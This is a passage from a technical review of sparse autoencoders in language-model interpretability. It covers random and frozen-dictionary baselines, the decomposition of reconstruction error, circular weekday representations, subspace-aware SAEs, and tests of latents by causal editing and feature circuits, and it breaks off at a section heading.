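They trained TopK SAEs with 32 active latents on 100 million tokens and drew 100 latents from each dictionary. A Llama model with 70 billion parameters described each latent, then used the description to judge whether the marked tokens in a text activate the latent. The score is the chance that the model ranks a correct example above an incorrect one, so random guessing would score 0.5.

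On Pythia-6.9B, the scores for the trained and randomised versions overlapped, while the noise control stayed near 0.5. Randomised versions of small models such as Pythia-70M scored relatively low, but the gap with the trained versions narrowed as the models grew. Trained and randomised models were also closer to each other in explained variance than either was to the noise control.

One measure did separate them. Heap and colleagues computed how widely each latent's activation spreads over different tokens:

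$$H = -\sum_t p_t \log_2 p_t$$

Here $p_t$ is the share of the latent's activation that falls on token $t$ in the texts that activate the latent most strongly. A latent that is active on a single token has an entropy $H$ of 0, and one spread evenly over eight tokens has an entropy of 3. In the trained models, entropy rose from layer to layer, as expected if later layers represent more abstract concepts. In the randomised models, it tended to be lower and did not rise, so their latents mostly responded to one or a few tokens.

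High entropy alone is not enough to show that a latent reflects something learned, because latents in the noise control also had high entropy, and nobody could describe them. A latent that has a good description and covers many different tokens is better evidence. Heap and colleagues call the measure preliminary.

### Why an untrained model yields readable latents

A random model still processes the same word in much the same way each time, because "Paris" always starts from the same vector and the random layers always apply the same operations. An SAE can therefore learn a latent for "Paris", and the description "the word Paris" will predict its activations well. The description is correct, although the model has learned nothing about Paris. Heap and colleagues accept that the SAE may be faithfully interpreting the simple computation that a random network performs.

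The mathematics is easiest to see for a single layer without a non-linear function. Suppose an input is a sparse sum of directions, $x = Dz$, where the columns of $D$ are the directions and most entries of $z$ are zero. Multiplying by a random matrix $W$ gives

$$Wx = (WD)z$$

The layer changes the directions from $D$ to $WD$ but leaves the sparse code $z$ unchanged. An SAE could therefore find the same structure in the text after the layer as before it, unless $W$ maps the directions too close together.

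Non-linear layers may add sparse structure. Heap and colleagues passed word vectors, and noise with the same mean and variance, through small random networks. In both cases, an SAE could reconstruct the outputs as well as the inputs with a sparser code. They leave open whether random transformers mainly preserve the structure of the text or create some of their own. If random transformers create sparse structure, a good sparse reconstruction is weak evidence that a model stores concepts in superposition.

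The study covered one family of models and one dataset. Heap and colleagues claim only that average labelling scores don't show whether SAEs find more in trained models than in random ones.

### Dictionaries with frozen parts

Korznikov and colleagues, whose tests on artificial activations separated good reconstruction from recovery, ran the other null test. They kept the trained language model and fixed parts of the SAE at random values. They searched layers 12 and 19 of Gemma-2-2B, and layer 16 of Llama-3-8B with 131,072 latents. There were three baselines:

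- **Frozen decoder:** the latents' directions are random and never change, but the encoder still learns when each latent should be active.
- **Frozen encoder:** random directions in the encoder determine which texts can activate each latent, and training adjusts only the thresholds and the decoder.
- **Soft-frozen decoder:** the latents' directions start at random and may turn, but their cosine similarity to the starting direction must stay at 0.8 or above. After every training step, the program pulls back any direction that has turned too far.

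The third baseline came from an observation during ordinary training. After 5% of the steps, most of a JumpReLU SAE's directions had hardly moved, but it already explained 80% of the variance, compared with 86% at the end.

In the introduction to their paper, Korznikov and colleagues compare the baselines with fully trained SAEs on four scores, measured at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B with 160 active latents.

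| Score | Baseline | Fully trained | Baseline that produced the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction (explained variance) | 0.79 | 0.85 | Soft-frozen decoder |
| Readability | 0.87 | 0.90 | Probably soft-frozen decoder |
| Sparse probing | 0.69 | 0.72 | Frozen decoder |
| Causal editing | 0.73 | 0.72 | Soft-frozen decoder |

The second row is uncertain because the body of the paper reports 0.88 for the soft-frozen BatchTopK dictionary. The readability test had GPT-4o-mini describe 200 latents and then judge, for 100 texts per latent, whether each text activates the latent. Sparse probing selects the latent that best distinguishes texts with a concept, such as a language or a profession, from texts without it. The sparse probing score is the accuracy of a classifier that uses only that latent.

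The RAVEL test measures causal editing. In "Paris is in France", the researchers replace some of the latents' values on "Paris" with those from "Tokyo". The model's output should then place Paris in Japan but still give French as the language spoken there. The score averages success at changing the one fact and at leaving the others alone.

The comparison takes the best baseline for each score, and no single baseline did well on all of them. These are the results for BatchTopK on the same layer:

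| | Explained variance | Probing, one latent | Probing, five latents | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

Guessing would score 0.5 on probing. Relative to that baseline, the frozen decoder kept 87% of the trained dictionary's advantage with one latent and 85% with five. That is a high share for random directions, but the word "match" in Korznikov and colleagues' abstract is too strong. Over three seeds, the fully trained SAEs were significantly better on explained variance in all 30 comparisons, on one-latent probing in 21 of 30, and on causal editing in 20 of 30. Three seeds are too few to conclude that the dictionaries are equally good in the remaining comparisons.

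### How random are the frozen dictionaries?

Shi and colleagues point out that every baseline still trains some of its parts. This matters most for readability and probing, which depend on when a latent is active and not on its direction. With a frozen decoder, the encoder can still learn an excellent detector for French, even though the latent's decoder direction is random. A high probing score for this baseline therefore doesn't show that the detectors are random.

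The frozen encoder is the harder test for those two scores, and it did worse. Its best-known score is 0.64 on one-latent probing, and only about 30% of its BatchTopK latents had a readability score above 0.7. Both are still better than one might expect from random detectors.

Korznikov and colleagues attribute much of the probing result to the size of the dictionary, because some of its tens of thousands of latents will correlate with a concept by chance. These latents need not lie close to the concept's direction. With 73,728 random directions in 2,304 dimensions, the best match for a given direction has a cosine similarity of only about 0.09. If the activations varied in just 100 dimensions, the best match would be about 0.4. The frozen decoder in the tables benefits somewhat from this, because the researchers drew its directions to follow the variation in real activations. With uniformly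 random directions, its explained variance fell from 0.57 to 0.43.

The soft-frozen decoder has more freedom than its name suggests. A cosine similarity of 0.8 allows a turn of 37 degrees. If $r$ is the random start and $u$ is a concept's direction at right angles to it, the latent may end up at

$$d = 0.8\,r + 0.6\,u$$

which has a similarity of 0.6 to the concept. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance of any latent being able to reach a given direction exactly is below $10^{-315}$. That rules out an exact match with an arbitrary concept, but not a substantial partial one.

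They also repeated the experiment with tighter limits. Adding their fully trained and completely frozen dictionaries, with the same uniform starting directions, gives the following comparison for BatchTopK:

| Largest turn from the start | Explained variance | Probing, one latent | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| 37° | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| 26° | 0.73 | 0.64 | 0.71 |
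| 18° | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| 0° | 0.43 | 0.67 | 0.56 |

Korznikov and colleagues stress that probing and editing scores barely change when the limit on how far directions can move from their random start is tightened from 37° to 18°. This supports their case against those scores. But going from 18° to no movement reduces both explained variance and the editing score by more than all the earlier steps combined, so directions can clearly learn a lot while staying near their random start.

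Small turns can have a large effect because many latents are active at once. Suppose 160 latents are equally active and each has turned 18° towards the same useful direction. Their learned parts add up to $160 \times 0.31 \approx 50$. Their random parts point in unrelated directions and mostly cancel, leaving about $0.95 \times \sqrt{160} \approx 12$. Real latents would not all turn the same way, but the example shows how the learned part can dominate the sum even when each latent's direction is still nearly random.

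Shi and colleagues also regard layer 12 as the only informative site for the causal editing test, which limits how far the tie there generalizes. At Gemma's layer 19 and in Llama, the trained dictionaries scored 0.51 to 0.53 and the baselines 0.48 to 0.52. An edit that changed nothing would score about 0.5, because it would fail to alter the target fact but leave all the others intact.

The experiments show that these scores can be high without freely learned directions, or in some cases without learned detectors, but not that trained dictionaries learn nothing. Korznikov and colleagues present their findings as a critique of evaluation methods, not a rejection of SAEs. They suspect that the encoder mostly picks good combinations from a rich list of random directions, but they haven't confirmed it.

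*Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) gives some direct evidence that training improves the directions. It used the dictionary of a trained TopK SAE as the starting point for a slower search, and measured agreement with the true concepts on combinations that had not occurred in training. With the trained dictionary, agreement began at 0.87 and reached 0.94 within five rounds. With a random dictionary, it began at 0.30 and took about 50 rounds to reach 0.94. The advantage was smaller for ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs. These results come from small problems with known concepts, so they may not carry over to language models.

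### Standard benchmarks and sharper tests

*SAEBench* (2025) compared more than 200 dictionaries, trained under one protocol, on eight scores. According to Shi and colleagues, those scores often conflict. For every design except Matryoshka, larger dictionaries scored better on readability but worse on absorption, so a researcher who checked only readability would miss this.

The benchmark paper also tests a random language model, which scored higher on Targeted Probe Perturbation than the trained model. The paper cautions against reading much into this, because the score is relative to each model's own probes, and the random model's probes were much less accurate to begin with.

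*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* found further reasons to distrust that score and Spurious Correlation Removal. When the tests turned off 500 latents, both scores fell as the SAEs trained, which would imply that training makes a dictionary worse. The audit also scored one fixed Gemma dictionary with five random seeds to find the smallest difference that a single run can detect. For one-latent probing, that difference is 0.035, which is larger than the 0.03 gap between the frozen decoder and the trained SAE. A newer version of the probing test uses 113 datasets instead of five and can detect differences of 0.004.

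A score can have low noise and still be invalid. The readability score is precise enough to detect differences of 0.016, yet random baselines do almost as well on it as trained dictionaries. The probing test is more precise, but it measures only whether latents can classify texts. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) built a dictionary directly from the weights that Gemma 3-4B uses to choose its next token, without training an SAE. On sparse probing, this dictionary matched separately trained SAEs at most of the four sites tested. It is not random, since the weights come from a trained model, but it shows that a dictionary can get a good probing score without SAE training.

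Some tests distinguish learned dictionaries from random ones. Shi and colleagues point to an experiment by Makelov and colleagues in which GPT-2 Small completes sentences like the one about Alice, Bob and the snack. The experiment tests whether editing a few latents changes the answer as much as copying in the activation from a different sentence. A dictionary with a frozen decoder did much worse than trained dictionaries. The test may separate them better because it limits the number of edits, so a dictionary can't succeed by spreading the change over many poorly aligned latents.

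In another test, on chess, dictionaries for the trained model had much better coverage than those for a random one. Heap and colleagues suggest that games differ from language, where rare words already correspond to meanings. A chess position also depends on the whole list of moves, so a model that only preserves its input won't represent the position in a readable form.

Even a score based on known facts needs controls. At the first layer of the chess model, where probes found little information about the board, the dictionaries still scored 0.52 on board reconstruction. When Karvonen and colleagues left out pieces on their starting squares, the score fell to 0.01, because most of the original score had come from pieces that anyone could place without following the game. Shi and colleagues found no equivalent check in the benchmarks for language models.

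Korznikov and colleagues propose that anyone who introduces a new SAE design should train all three frozen baselines on the same data, repeat the runs with several seeds where possible, and report the gap for each score separately. Each dictionary takes about 12 GPU-hours to train on Gemma-2-2B, so the three baselines add about 36 GPU-hours per seed.

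## What the reconstruction leaves out

A dictionary that explains 85% of the variance in a layer's activations leaves 15% unexplained, and some of the concepts the model uses may be in that remainder. On each token, the remainder is the reconstruction error, the difference between the activation and its copy:

$$e = h - \hat{h}$$

A dictionary can fall short for several reasons, and each needs a different remedy.

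| Source of the shortfall | Example | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Too few latents | The model represents a rare chemical element, but the dictionary has no latent for it. | A larger dictionary |
| An encoder that misses available latents | The dictionary has a latent for the element, but the encoder leaves it inactive on some texts that mention the element. | A better encoder for the same dictionary |
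| The wrong shape of unit | The model represents the days of the week on a circle, but each latent has only a single direction. | Groups of latents that cover a plane or a larger subspace |

Lamsiyah and colleagues point out that a failed search for a concept could have any of these causes. They advise researchers to change the suspected cause and keep the other conditions the same.

### Splitting the error in two

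Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, studied the errors of published dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. They used linear regression to predict the error from the activation:

$$e = Bh + c + r$$

The matrix $B$ and the vector $c$ are the same for every token. The predictable part, $Bh + c$, is the linear error, and the rest, $r$, is the nonlinear error.

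A missing concept tends to produce linear error. If a layer has two neurons and the dictionary has only the direction (1, 0), the error on every token is the second neuron's activation, so the regression predicts it perfectly.

An encoder's mistakes tend to produce nonlinear error. Suppose a latent has a threshold of 0.5, and its concept has strengths of 0, 0.4 and 2 on three tokens. The latent misses the 0.4 because it is below the threshold, so the reconstruction falls short by 0, 0.4 and 0. These errors are not a linear function of the concept's strength.

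The researchers fitted the regression on 150,000 activations and tested it on 97,000 others. It predicted between 15% and 72% of the variance in the error, depending on the dictionary. The cosine similarity between the predicted error and the activation was only about 0.5, so the regression wasn't simply undoing shrinkage, which would have made the two point in almost exactly the same direction.

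### What a larger dictionary or a better encoder changes

If linear error consists largely of missing concepts, it should shrink as the dictionary grows. At the middle layers of both Gemma models, Engels and colleagues found that larger dictionaries with the same L0 had less linear error, while nonlinear error stayed roughly constant. With invented numbers, a larger dictionary might reduce linear error from 15% of the variance to 7%, while nonlinear error stayed at 15%.

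If this trend continues, adding latents at a fixed L0 will never make the copy exact, which is consistent with the error floor that Gao and colleagues found for GPT-4. The trend is less clear at other layers, where nonlinear error also seemed to fall somewhat in larger dictionaries. Raising L0 also reduced nonlinear error.

To test the encoder, the researchers kept each dictionary but replaced its encoder with gradient pursuit, a slower method that chooses latents step by step for each activation. With the same number of active latents, the unexplained variance fell by only 3–5%, and the nonlinear error hardly changed. The encoder therefore seems to cause only a small part of the error in these dictionaries. But gradient pursuit may also miss the best combination of latents, and each dictionary was trained together with its original encoder.

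The nonlinear error probably contains fewer missing concepts than the linear error. Engels and colleagues trained a new SAE on each type of error. The SAE trained on nonlinear error left 59% of the variance unexplained, compared with 54% for the one trained on linear error, and descriptions of its latents scored about five percentage points lower. These differences are small, so the nonlinear error may well contain some missing concepts too.

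They suspect that much of the nonlinear error comes from the SAE itself, when it learns slightly wrong directions or strengths. To test this, they used an SAE's reconstructions as artificial activations, because they knew every direction in them. Noise added to these activations appeared mostly as linear error, while noise added to the SAE's output appeared mostly as nonlinear error. But the method did not work on sums of random vectors, so it depends on how closely the artificial activations resemble real ones.

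### How much the error affects predictions

Replacing activations with their reconstructions makes a model's predictions worse, but the usual score makes the damage look small. This score is the share of the activations' contribution to the predictions that the reconstructions recover. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (Dalili and Mahdavi, 2026) reports scores of 99.6–99.7% for three SAE designs at layer 7 of GPT-2 Small.

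Suppose the prediction loss is 3 with the original activations and 10 with the activations set to zero. A score of 99.6% then means a loss of 3.028, which raises perplexity by about 3%. A score of 98.7% means a loss of 3.091, which raises perplexity by about 10%. The increase in perplexity can therefore triple when the score drops by less than one percentage point.

Engels and colleagues tested how much each part of the error contributes to this damage by adding either the linear or the nonlinear error back to the copy. Each part restored the model's predictions roughly in proportion to its size. Leaving out the nonlinear error therefore harms the predictions too, and a larger dictionary may not remove that error.

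The damage doesn't prove that the dictionary lacks a concept, because slightly wrong directions for known concepts would also make predictions worse. Engels and colleagues describe earlier experiments in which Wes Gurnee found that SAE errors harm predictions more than random changes of the same size. Other researchers later compared SAE errors with changes along the difference between two randomly chosen activations, and the extra harm disappeared. SAE errors may therefore be no more harmful than changing one realistic activation into another.

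### Days of the week on a circle

A dictionary can have low reconstruction error even if its units have the wrong shape. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) looks for concepts that need more than one dimension. It calls such a concept irreducible if no rotation splits it into two independent parts, or into parts that never occur together. Latitude and longitude could be reducible because a model can represent them separately. A circle is irreducible because its coordinates constrain each other. On a circle of radius 1, if the first coordinate is 0.6, the second must be 0.8 or −0.8.

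They searched for these concepts in SAE dictionaries for GPT-2 and Mistral 7B:

1. Group the latents whose directions are similar.
2. Reconstruct activations using the latents of one group at a time.
3. Plot the results along their main directions of variation and look for shapes, or score the shapes automatically.

One group of latents in layer 7 of GPT-2 placed the days of the week around a circle in calendar order. Other groups did the same for months and for the years of the 20th century, and the researchers also found circles of days and months in Mistral 7B. The dictionaries had kept this information, but nobody would have seen the circles by inspecting latents one at a time.

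Interventions on Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B indicated that both models use the circles for calculations such as finding the day two days after Saturday. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, tested the weekday representation in Llama 3.1 8B more directly. They computed the average activation for each day, moved a prompt's activation from one average towards the next in small steps, and asked the model what day it was. The probabilities of the day names changed smoothly.

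Models don't necessarily use every circle they contain. *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) cites work by Feucht and colleagues in which a model represented a repeating sequence as a circle but didn't use the circle for the computation.

### One circle, several latents

An SAE could cover the plane of the weekday circle with three directions, 120 degrees apart. If the seven days are evenly spaced on a circle of radius 1 and Monday lies along one of the directions, Monday needs one active latent and every other day needs two. The average L0 is then 1.86 and the average L1 penalty is 1.64.

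With seven latents, one for each day, both averages are 1. Both dictionaries reconstruct the seven days exactly, so the sparsity term favours the second. Someone reading its latents would find "Monday" and "Tuesday" but nothing showing that they are neighbours on a circle. That information is in the angles between the latents' directions.

Seven latents are not enough if the model also uses the points between the days. With one active latent, the copy of a point halfway between two days has an error of 43% of the circle's radius. Dalili and Mahdavi prove a general lower bound on the number of directions $N$ needed to keep every error below $\varepsilon$:

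$$N \ge C\left(\frac{t}{\varepsilon}\right)^{(d-k)/k}$$

Here $d$ is the number of dimensions the concept occupies, $k$ is the number of directions the SAE can use at once, $t$ is the size of the activations, and $C$ is a constant. The bound holds only when $k$ is smaller than $d$ and the concept varies continuously over at least some region. With one active latent, halving the allowed error doubles the bound for a circle and multiplies it by 32 for a six-dimensional concept. If the SAE can use $d$ latents at once, $d$ directions are enough.

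A low L0 can therefore cause severe splitting. On artificial data, Dalili and Mahdavi counted how many TopK latents made up most of the dictionary's contribution to one concept's subspace. When they cut L0 from 64 to 32, the count rose from about 32 to 647 for a 16-dimensional concept but stayed near eight for a four-dimensional one.

### How dictionaries cover curved concepts

Researchers often call a curved set of activations a manifold. Bhalla and colleagues distinguish three ways an SAE can represent one. The SAE captures the manifold if the same small group of latents reconstructs every point on it. It shatters the manifold if different latents cover different regions with little overlap. They call the intermediate case dilution, where many overlapping latents cover the manifold and no small group is enough to reconstruct it.

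The first test used artificial mixtures of 48 shapes, including circles, spheres and spirals. The SAEs captured the shapes best with an L0 of about 4. Shapes tended to shatter when L0 was lower and to be diluted when it was higher.

They then searched layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B with five SAE designs: L1, JumpReLU, TopK, BatchTopK and Matryoshka. For concepts such as age, temperature, colour and days, they added the most useful latents one at a time and measured how well the selected latents reconstructed the concept. The reconstruction kept improving well past the number of latents that would have been enough if the dictionaries had captured the concepts, so on average the dictionaries diluted them across more latents.

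Individual latents responded mainly to part of a concept. In sentences about years, many responded to the year's last digit, so they were active for every tenth year, while others carried information about the decade. For weekdays, different latents covered the regions around different days.

Bhalla and colleagues suggest that curved concepts explain some of the disagreement between training runs, since two dictionaries can divide the same curve at different places. When they compared SAE designs, the latents matched poorly, but the arrangement of points within a given concept was very similar across designs. Curved concepts can't explain every failure, though, because SAEs also mixed and missed concepts on artificial data in which every concept was a direction.

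To find these groups without labels, Bhalla and colleagues modelled which latents are active together:

$$p(s) \propto \exp\Big(\sum_{i<j} J_{ij}s_is_j + \sum_i b_is_i\Big)$$

Here $s_i$ is 1 if latent $i$ is active and −1 if not, and $b_i$ accounts for how often it is active. The coupling $J_{ij}$ is positive if two latents tend to be active together and negative if they exclude each other, after allowing for the other latents. "Monday" and "Tuesday" latents can therefore belong to the same group even if they are almost never active together.

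In a small test on three known concepts, with only three latents per concept, the couplings separated the groups clearly, whereas similarity between directions did not. The method also found a group the researchers had not looked for, which represents degrees of uncertainty in scientific measurements. They still call such grouping a workaround, because latents that respond to several concepts make the groups unreliable.

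### Latents active on many tokens

Some latents are active on a large share of tokens, so they don't fit the assumption that concepts are rare. Such a latent may be a failure of the search, for instance a direction that improves the reconstruction of many unrelated texts. Or it may represent something that is present on most tokens, such as the token's position. Engels, Michaud and colleagues cite work showing that GPT-2's learned position vectors form a helix.

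Bhalla and colleagues note that latents active everywhere appear to go with every concept but carry no information specific to any of them. They model these associations as a result of the latents' high frequency. This keeps the latents from dominating the groups, but frequency alone doesn't show what they represent.

Engels, Smith and Tegmark allow for a dense part of the activation, which could be noise or structure that no small set of directions can represent. They assume SAEs can't learn this part, so their results don't show whether frequently active latents represent real concepts.

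### Searching for subspaces

Dalili and Mahdavi's Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoder (SASA) replaces single latents with groups of directions. Their GPT-2 dictionary has 4,096 groups of six directions each. For each token, the encoder keeps the 20 groups with the strongest response and sets the rest to zero. The directions within an active group can take any values, so the weekdays don't each need their own group.

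SASA was compared with TopK, BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs, using the same training data, the same total number of directions and 120 active values per token. The table shows the best score among these three designs for each measure.

| | Best ordinary SAE | SASA |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction score with the reconstruction | 99.7% | 98.7% |
| Absorption of first letters | 21.4% | 8.7% |
| Absorption in ten families, such as weekdays and colours | 46.4% | 23.9% |
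| Accuracy at naming the family member, such as Tuesday | 68.9% | 86.2% |
| Description score | 88.4% | 83.2% |

The accuracy result is the strongest, because each method could use at most six directions. The comparison of absorption in families is less fair, because it scores a whole SASA group against individual SAE latents. With groups of two directions instead of six, SASA's absorption in families was 43.4%, not much better than the best ordinary SAE. SASA also damages the model's predictions more, and its groups are harder to describe.

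Wider groups can create the opposite problem, because a simple concept may not need all the directions in its group. SASA adds a penalty that encourages groups to use fewer dimensions. On artificial data, the penalty reduced the number used for one-dimensional concepts from 7.1 to 4.2, still more than the one they need. Groups for eight-dimensional concepts kept nearly all of their dimensions.

In Mistral 7B, Dalili and Mahdavi removed the part of the activation that lay in the subspace of one weekday group. This cut the total probability of weekday names from 90% to 45% in places where the model would normally predict one. Adding a vector from that subspace elsewhere raised the probability from 5% to 52%, and to 80% at double strength, while control vectors raised it to 12% at most. The group affects whether the model names a weekday, but this test doesn't show whether the model uses the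 order of the days.

### A ring or seven separate states?

A circle drawn through seven points includes many points that the model may never use. Gupta and colleagues tested this by moving weekday activations around the circle in equal steps, mainly in Llama 3.1 8B. When they did this at layer 2, activations in later layers changed little near each day and rapidly between days. At layer 28, close to the output, the change was smoother. A smooth change in the predicted day names is therefore weak evidence that the model represents points between days.

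Those points could naturally represent times of day. Engels, Michaud and colleagues reported that the circle in Mistral 7B reflects continuous time. Gupta and colleagues tested Llama with sentences that combined each day with 22 clock hours. Late hours moved the activation slightly towards the next day, but by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Adding "very rainy" caused shifts of similar size.

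The model then completed sentences such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around". Moving the activation along the circle of days hardly changed the predicted hour, but moving it along a direction outside the circle, taken from the difference between late and early times, changed the prediction by one to two hours. In ordinary web text, the activations also gathered around the seven days rather than between them.

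If the weekdays are seven separate states, a dictionary with one latent for each day may leave out very little. The large error halfway between two days would hardly matter, because the model rarely produces activations there. Ages and temperatures may be different, since they have meaningful values between any two examples, but Gupta and colleagues tested only weekdays.

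## Testing recovered concepts by changing them

Because training a sparse autoencoder uses a language model's activations but not its output, researchers have to test whether a latent is faithful in a separate experiment after the search:

1. Choose a measure of the model's behaviour, such as how strongly it prefers "are" to "is" after "The teachers", and rank the latents by their estimated indirect effect on it.
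2. Edit one of the highest-ranked latents, for instance by setting it to zero or to its value on a contrasting text.
3. Run the rest of the model on the edited activation and record how the measure changes.

The ranking usually comes from gradient attribution, which is only an estimate, so the third step is the actual test.

### Keeping the reconstruction error

When Bricken and colleagues turned off their Arabic-script latent, they kept the reconstruction error $e$. In general, the activation is $h = b + Dz + e$, where the columns of $D$ are the dictionary's directions, and an edit that changes the code from $z$ to $z'$ but keeps the error gives

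$$h' = b + Dz' + e = h + D(z' - z)$$

In the earlier toy example with two neurons, the activation was (3, 1.1) and its copy was (2.8, 1). The only active latent had direction (1, 0) and activation 1.8. The table shows how different edits affect an output measure $m = h_1 + 5h_2$.

| Edit | Activation | $m$ | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (3, 1.1) | 8.5 | 0 |
| Latent off, error kept | (1.2, 1.1) | 6.7 | −1.8 |
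| Latent off, error lost | (1, 1) | 6.0 | −2.5 |
| Latent unchanged, error lost | (2.8, 1) | 7.8 | −0.7 |

Without the error, the latent seems to have an effect of 2.5, but 0.7 of that comes from the poor copy. In a real model, the damage from the copy could easily be larger than the effect of a single latent.

Keeping the error has a drawback too, because turning off a latent may then not remove the whole concept. The edited activation still contains 0.2 of the first direction, which shrinkage had left in the error.

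Lamsiyah and colleagues add that such an edit can still produce an activation the model would never produce by itself. They recommend controls such as making an edit of the same size elsewhere, using replacement values that occur naturally, and measuring behaviour that should not change.

### Circuits of latents and circuits of neurons

Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, tested latents throughout Pythia-70M. They trained SAEs on the attention output, MLP output and residual stream of every layer. They treated each latent as a part of the model, and did the same with the reconstruction errors, which made up 1–15% of the variance, so that nothing was lost. They then looked for circuits, small sets of connected parts that account for a behaviour.

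The behaviour was subject-verb agreement. After "The athlete that the managers like", for example, the model should prefer "does" to "do". The researchers used four sentence structures and paired each sentence with one whose subject was plural instead of singular, or the reverse.

Ordinary gradient attribution underestimated some effects in the early layers, so they averaged the gradient over ten points between a latent's two values. This helps when an effect levels off, as in the earlier example, where the output measure stopped rising once a latent's activation reached 1. At an activation of 3, the ordinary estimate was zero, although the true effect was 1. Of ten evenly spaced points from 0 to 2.7, four have a slope of 1 and the rest have a slope of zero, so the average slope is 0.4 and the new estimate is 3 × 0.4 = 1.2.

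To score a circuit $C$, the researchers set everything outside it to its average value and computed how much of the behaviour remained:

$$\frac{m(C) - m(\emptyset)}{m(M) - m(\emptyset)}$$

Here $M$ is the whole model and $\emptyset$ is a model with every part set to its average. If the measure is 4 for the whole model, 0 for the averaged one and 2.4 for the circuit, the circuit explains 60% of the behaviour.

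Fewer than 100 latents and error terms explained most of the behaviour, while it took about 1,500 neurons to explain half of it. Turning off a few parts of the latent circuits eliminated the model's performance on the task, but doing the same with neurons required turning off hundreds. Human raters also found the latents significantly easier to interpret than neurons.

The comparison is less one-sided than it looks from these numbers, because each error term is a whole vector but counts as only one part. Marks and colleagues acknowledged this and repeated the test without error terms. Removing the error terms for the residual stream severely disrupted the model and limited how much any circuit could explain. Removing only the error terms for the attention and MLP outputs did less harm.

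The researchers also labelled every part of one circuit by hand. Some of its latents detect whether the subject is singular or plural and directly favour matching verbs. Others carry this information past the clause between subject and verb. The account is readable, but the circuit has 86 parts and explains only 21% of the behaviour. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) also disputes the advantage over neurons, claiming that circuits of neurons can be small too.

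### Removing a gender cue from a classifier

Marks and colleagues then used latents to correct a classifier that relied on the wrong information. They trained it on Pythia-70M's activations to tell professors from nurses by their biographies. All the professors in the training data were men and all the nurses were women, so the classifier could match the labels equally well by using profession or gender.

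The researchers found a circuit of 67 latents for the classifier and examined the texts that activated each latent and the next tokens it made more likely. They judged 55 of the latents irrelevant to profession, for instance because they promoted words associated with women, and turned them off. They used biographies of male nurses and female professors only to test the result, on a set with equal numbers of all four combinations of gender and profession.

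| Classifier | Accuracy on profession | Accuracy on gender | Profession accuracy in the worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| 55 latents turned off | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| The same, then trained further on the biased data | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| 55 neurons set to their averages | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

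Accuracy on gender measures how often the classifier's answers match the person's gender, so 50% means the gender cue is gone. The neurons had an unfair advantage because the researchers picked them using gender labels from the balanced data. The researchers had first tried to pick neurons by working out what each one represented, but gave up because almost none were interpretable.

This result is good evidence that latents can be useful. It also shows that most of the gender signal reached the classifier through the 55 latents, but not that each of them is a separate concept in Pythia. A group of latents that divides up gender arbitrarily could pass the same test. The researchers knew what the unwanted cue was because they had built the dataset, although in principle the method doesn't require this.

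### An edit that opens an unused route

As mentioned earlier, an edit can change the output through a route that the model doesn't normally use. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, illustrate this with a network that has three neurons and simply returns its input. For an input $x$, the neurons and the output are

$$h = (x,\ 0,\ x), \qquad y = 2h_2 + h_3$$

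The first neuron holds the input but has no connection to the output. The second could affect the output but is always zero. The third carries the input to the output.

Suppose experimenters run the network on the input 1 and want it to behave as if the input were 3. They copy over the activation along the direction (0.71, 0.71, 0), which mixes the first two neurons and leaves out the third.

1. The activation is (1, 0, 1) for the input 1 and (3, 0, 3) for the input 3.
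2. Along the chosen direction, these have values of 0.71 and 2.12, a difference of 1.41.
3. Adding 1.41 times the direction to the first activation gives (2, 1, 1).
4. The output is 2 × 1 + 1 = 3.

The edit works perfectly, even though the chosen direction leaves out the only neuron that normally carries the signal. The edit takes information about the input from the first neuron and writes it into the second neuron, which then changes the output.

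Makelov and colleagues found the same effect in GPT-2 Small on sentences such as "Then, Mary and John went to the store. John gave a book to", which the model should complete with "Mary". They used a supervised search to find directions that seemed to encode which name came first. They then copied in the values along these directions from sentences with the names in the opposite order, and measured the percentage by which this reduced the model's preference for the correct name. A reduction above 100% means that the model prefers the wrong name on average.

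| What the researchers copied | Preference lost |
|---|---|
| One direction in the eighth layer's MLP | 46.7% |
| The same direction without the part that cannot affect the output | 13.5% |
| The entire MLP activation | −8% |
| One direction in the residual stream | 140.7% |
| The same direction without the part that cannot affect later layers' reading of it | 127.5% |

If the MLP normally carried the order of the names, copying its entire activation should have worked at least as well as copying one direction. Instead, copying the entire activation slightly strengthened the correct answer. Removing the part of the direction that cannot affect the output also removed most of the direction's effect, as expected from the three-neuron example. The residual-stream direction passed both checks.

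At least three quarters of the dimensions of this MLP's neuron activation space have no effect on its output, so many such misleading directions could exist. Makelov and colleagues think edits to the residual stream are less prone to this problem.

This experiment searched for directions that change the model's answers. An SAE is instead trained to reconstruct activations, and a direction that hardly varies contributes little to reconstruction. In the three-neuron network, representing the second neuron would not improve an SAE's reconstruction. Latents may therefore be less likely to mislead in this way, but researchers can reintroduce the problem by choosing the latents with the largest effects or by setting latents far above their normal values, as Templeton and colleagues did with the latent for the Golden Gate Bridge.

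### Latents hidden by backup routes

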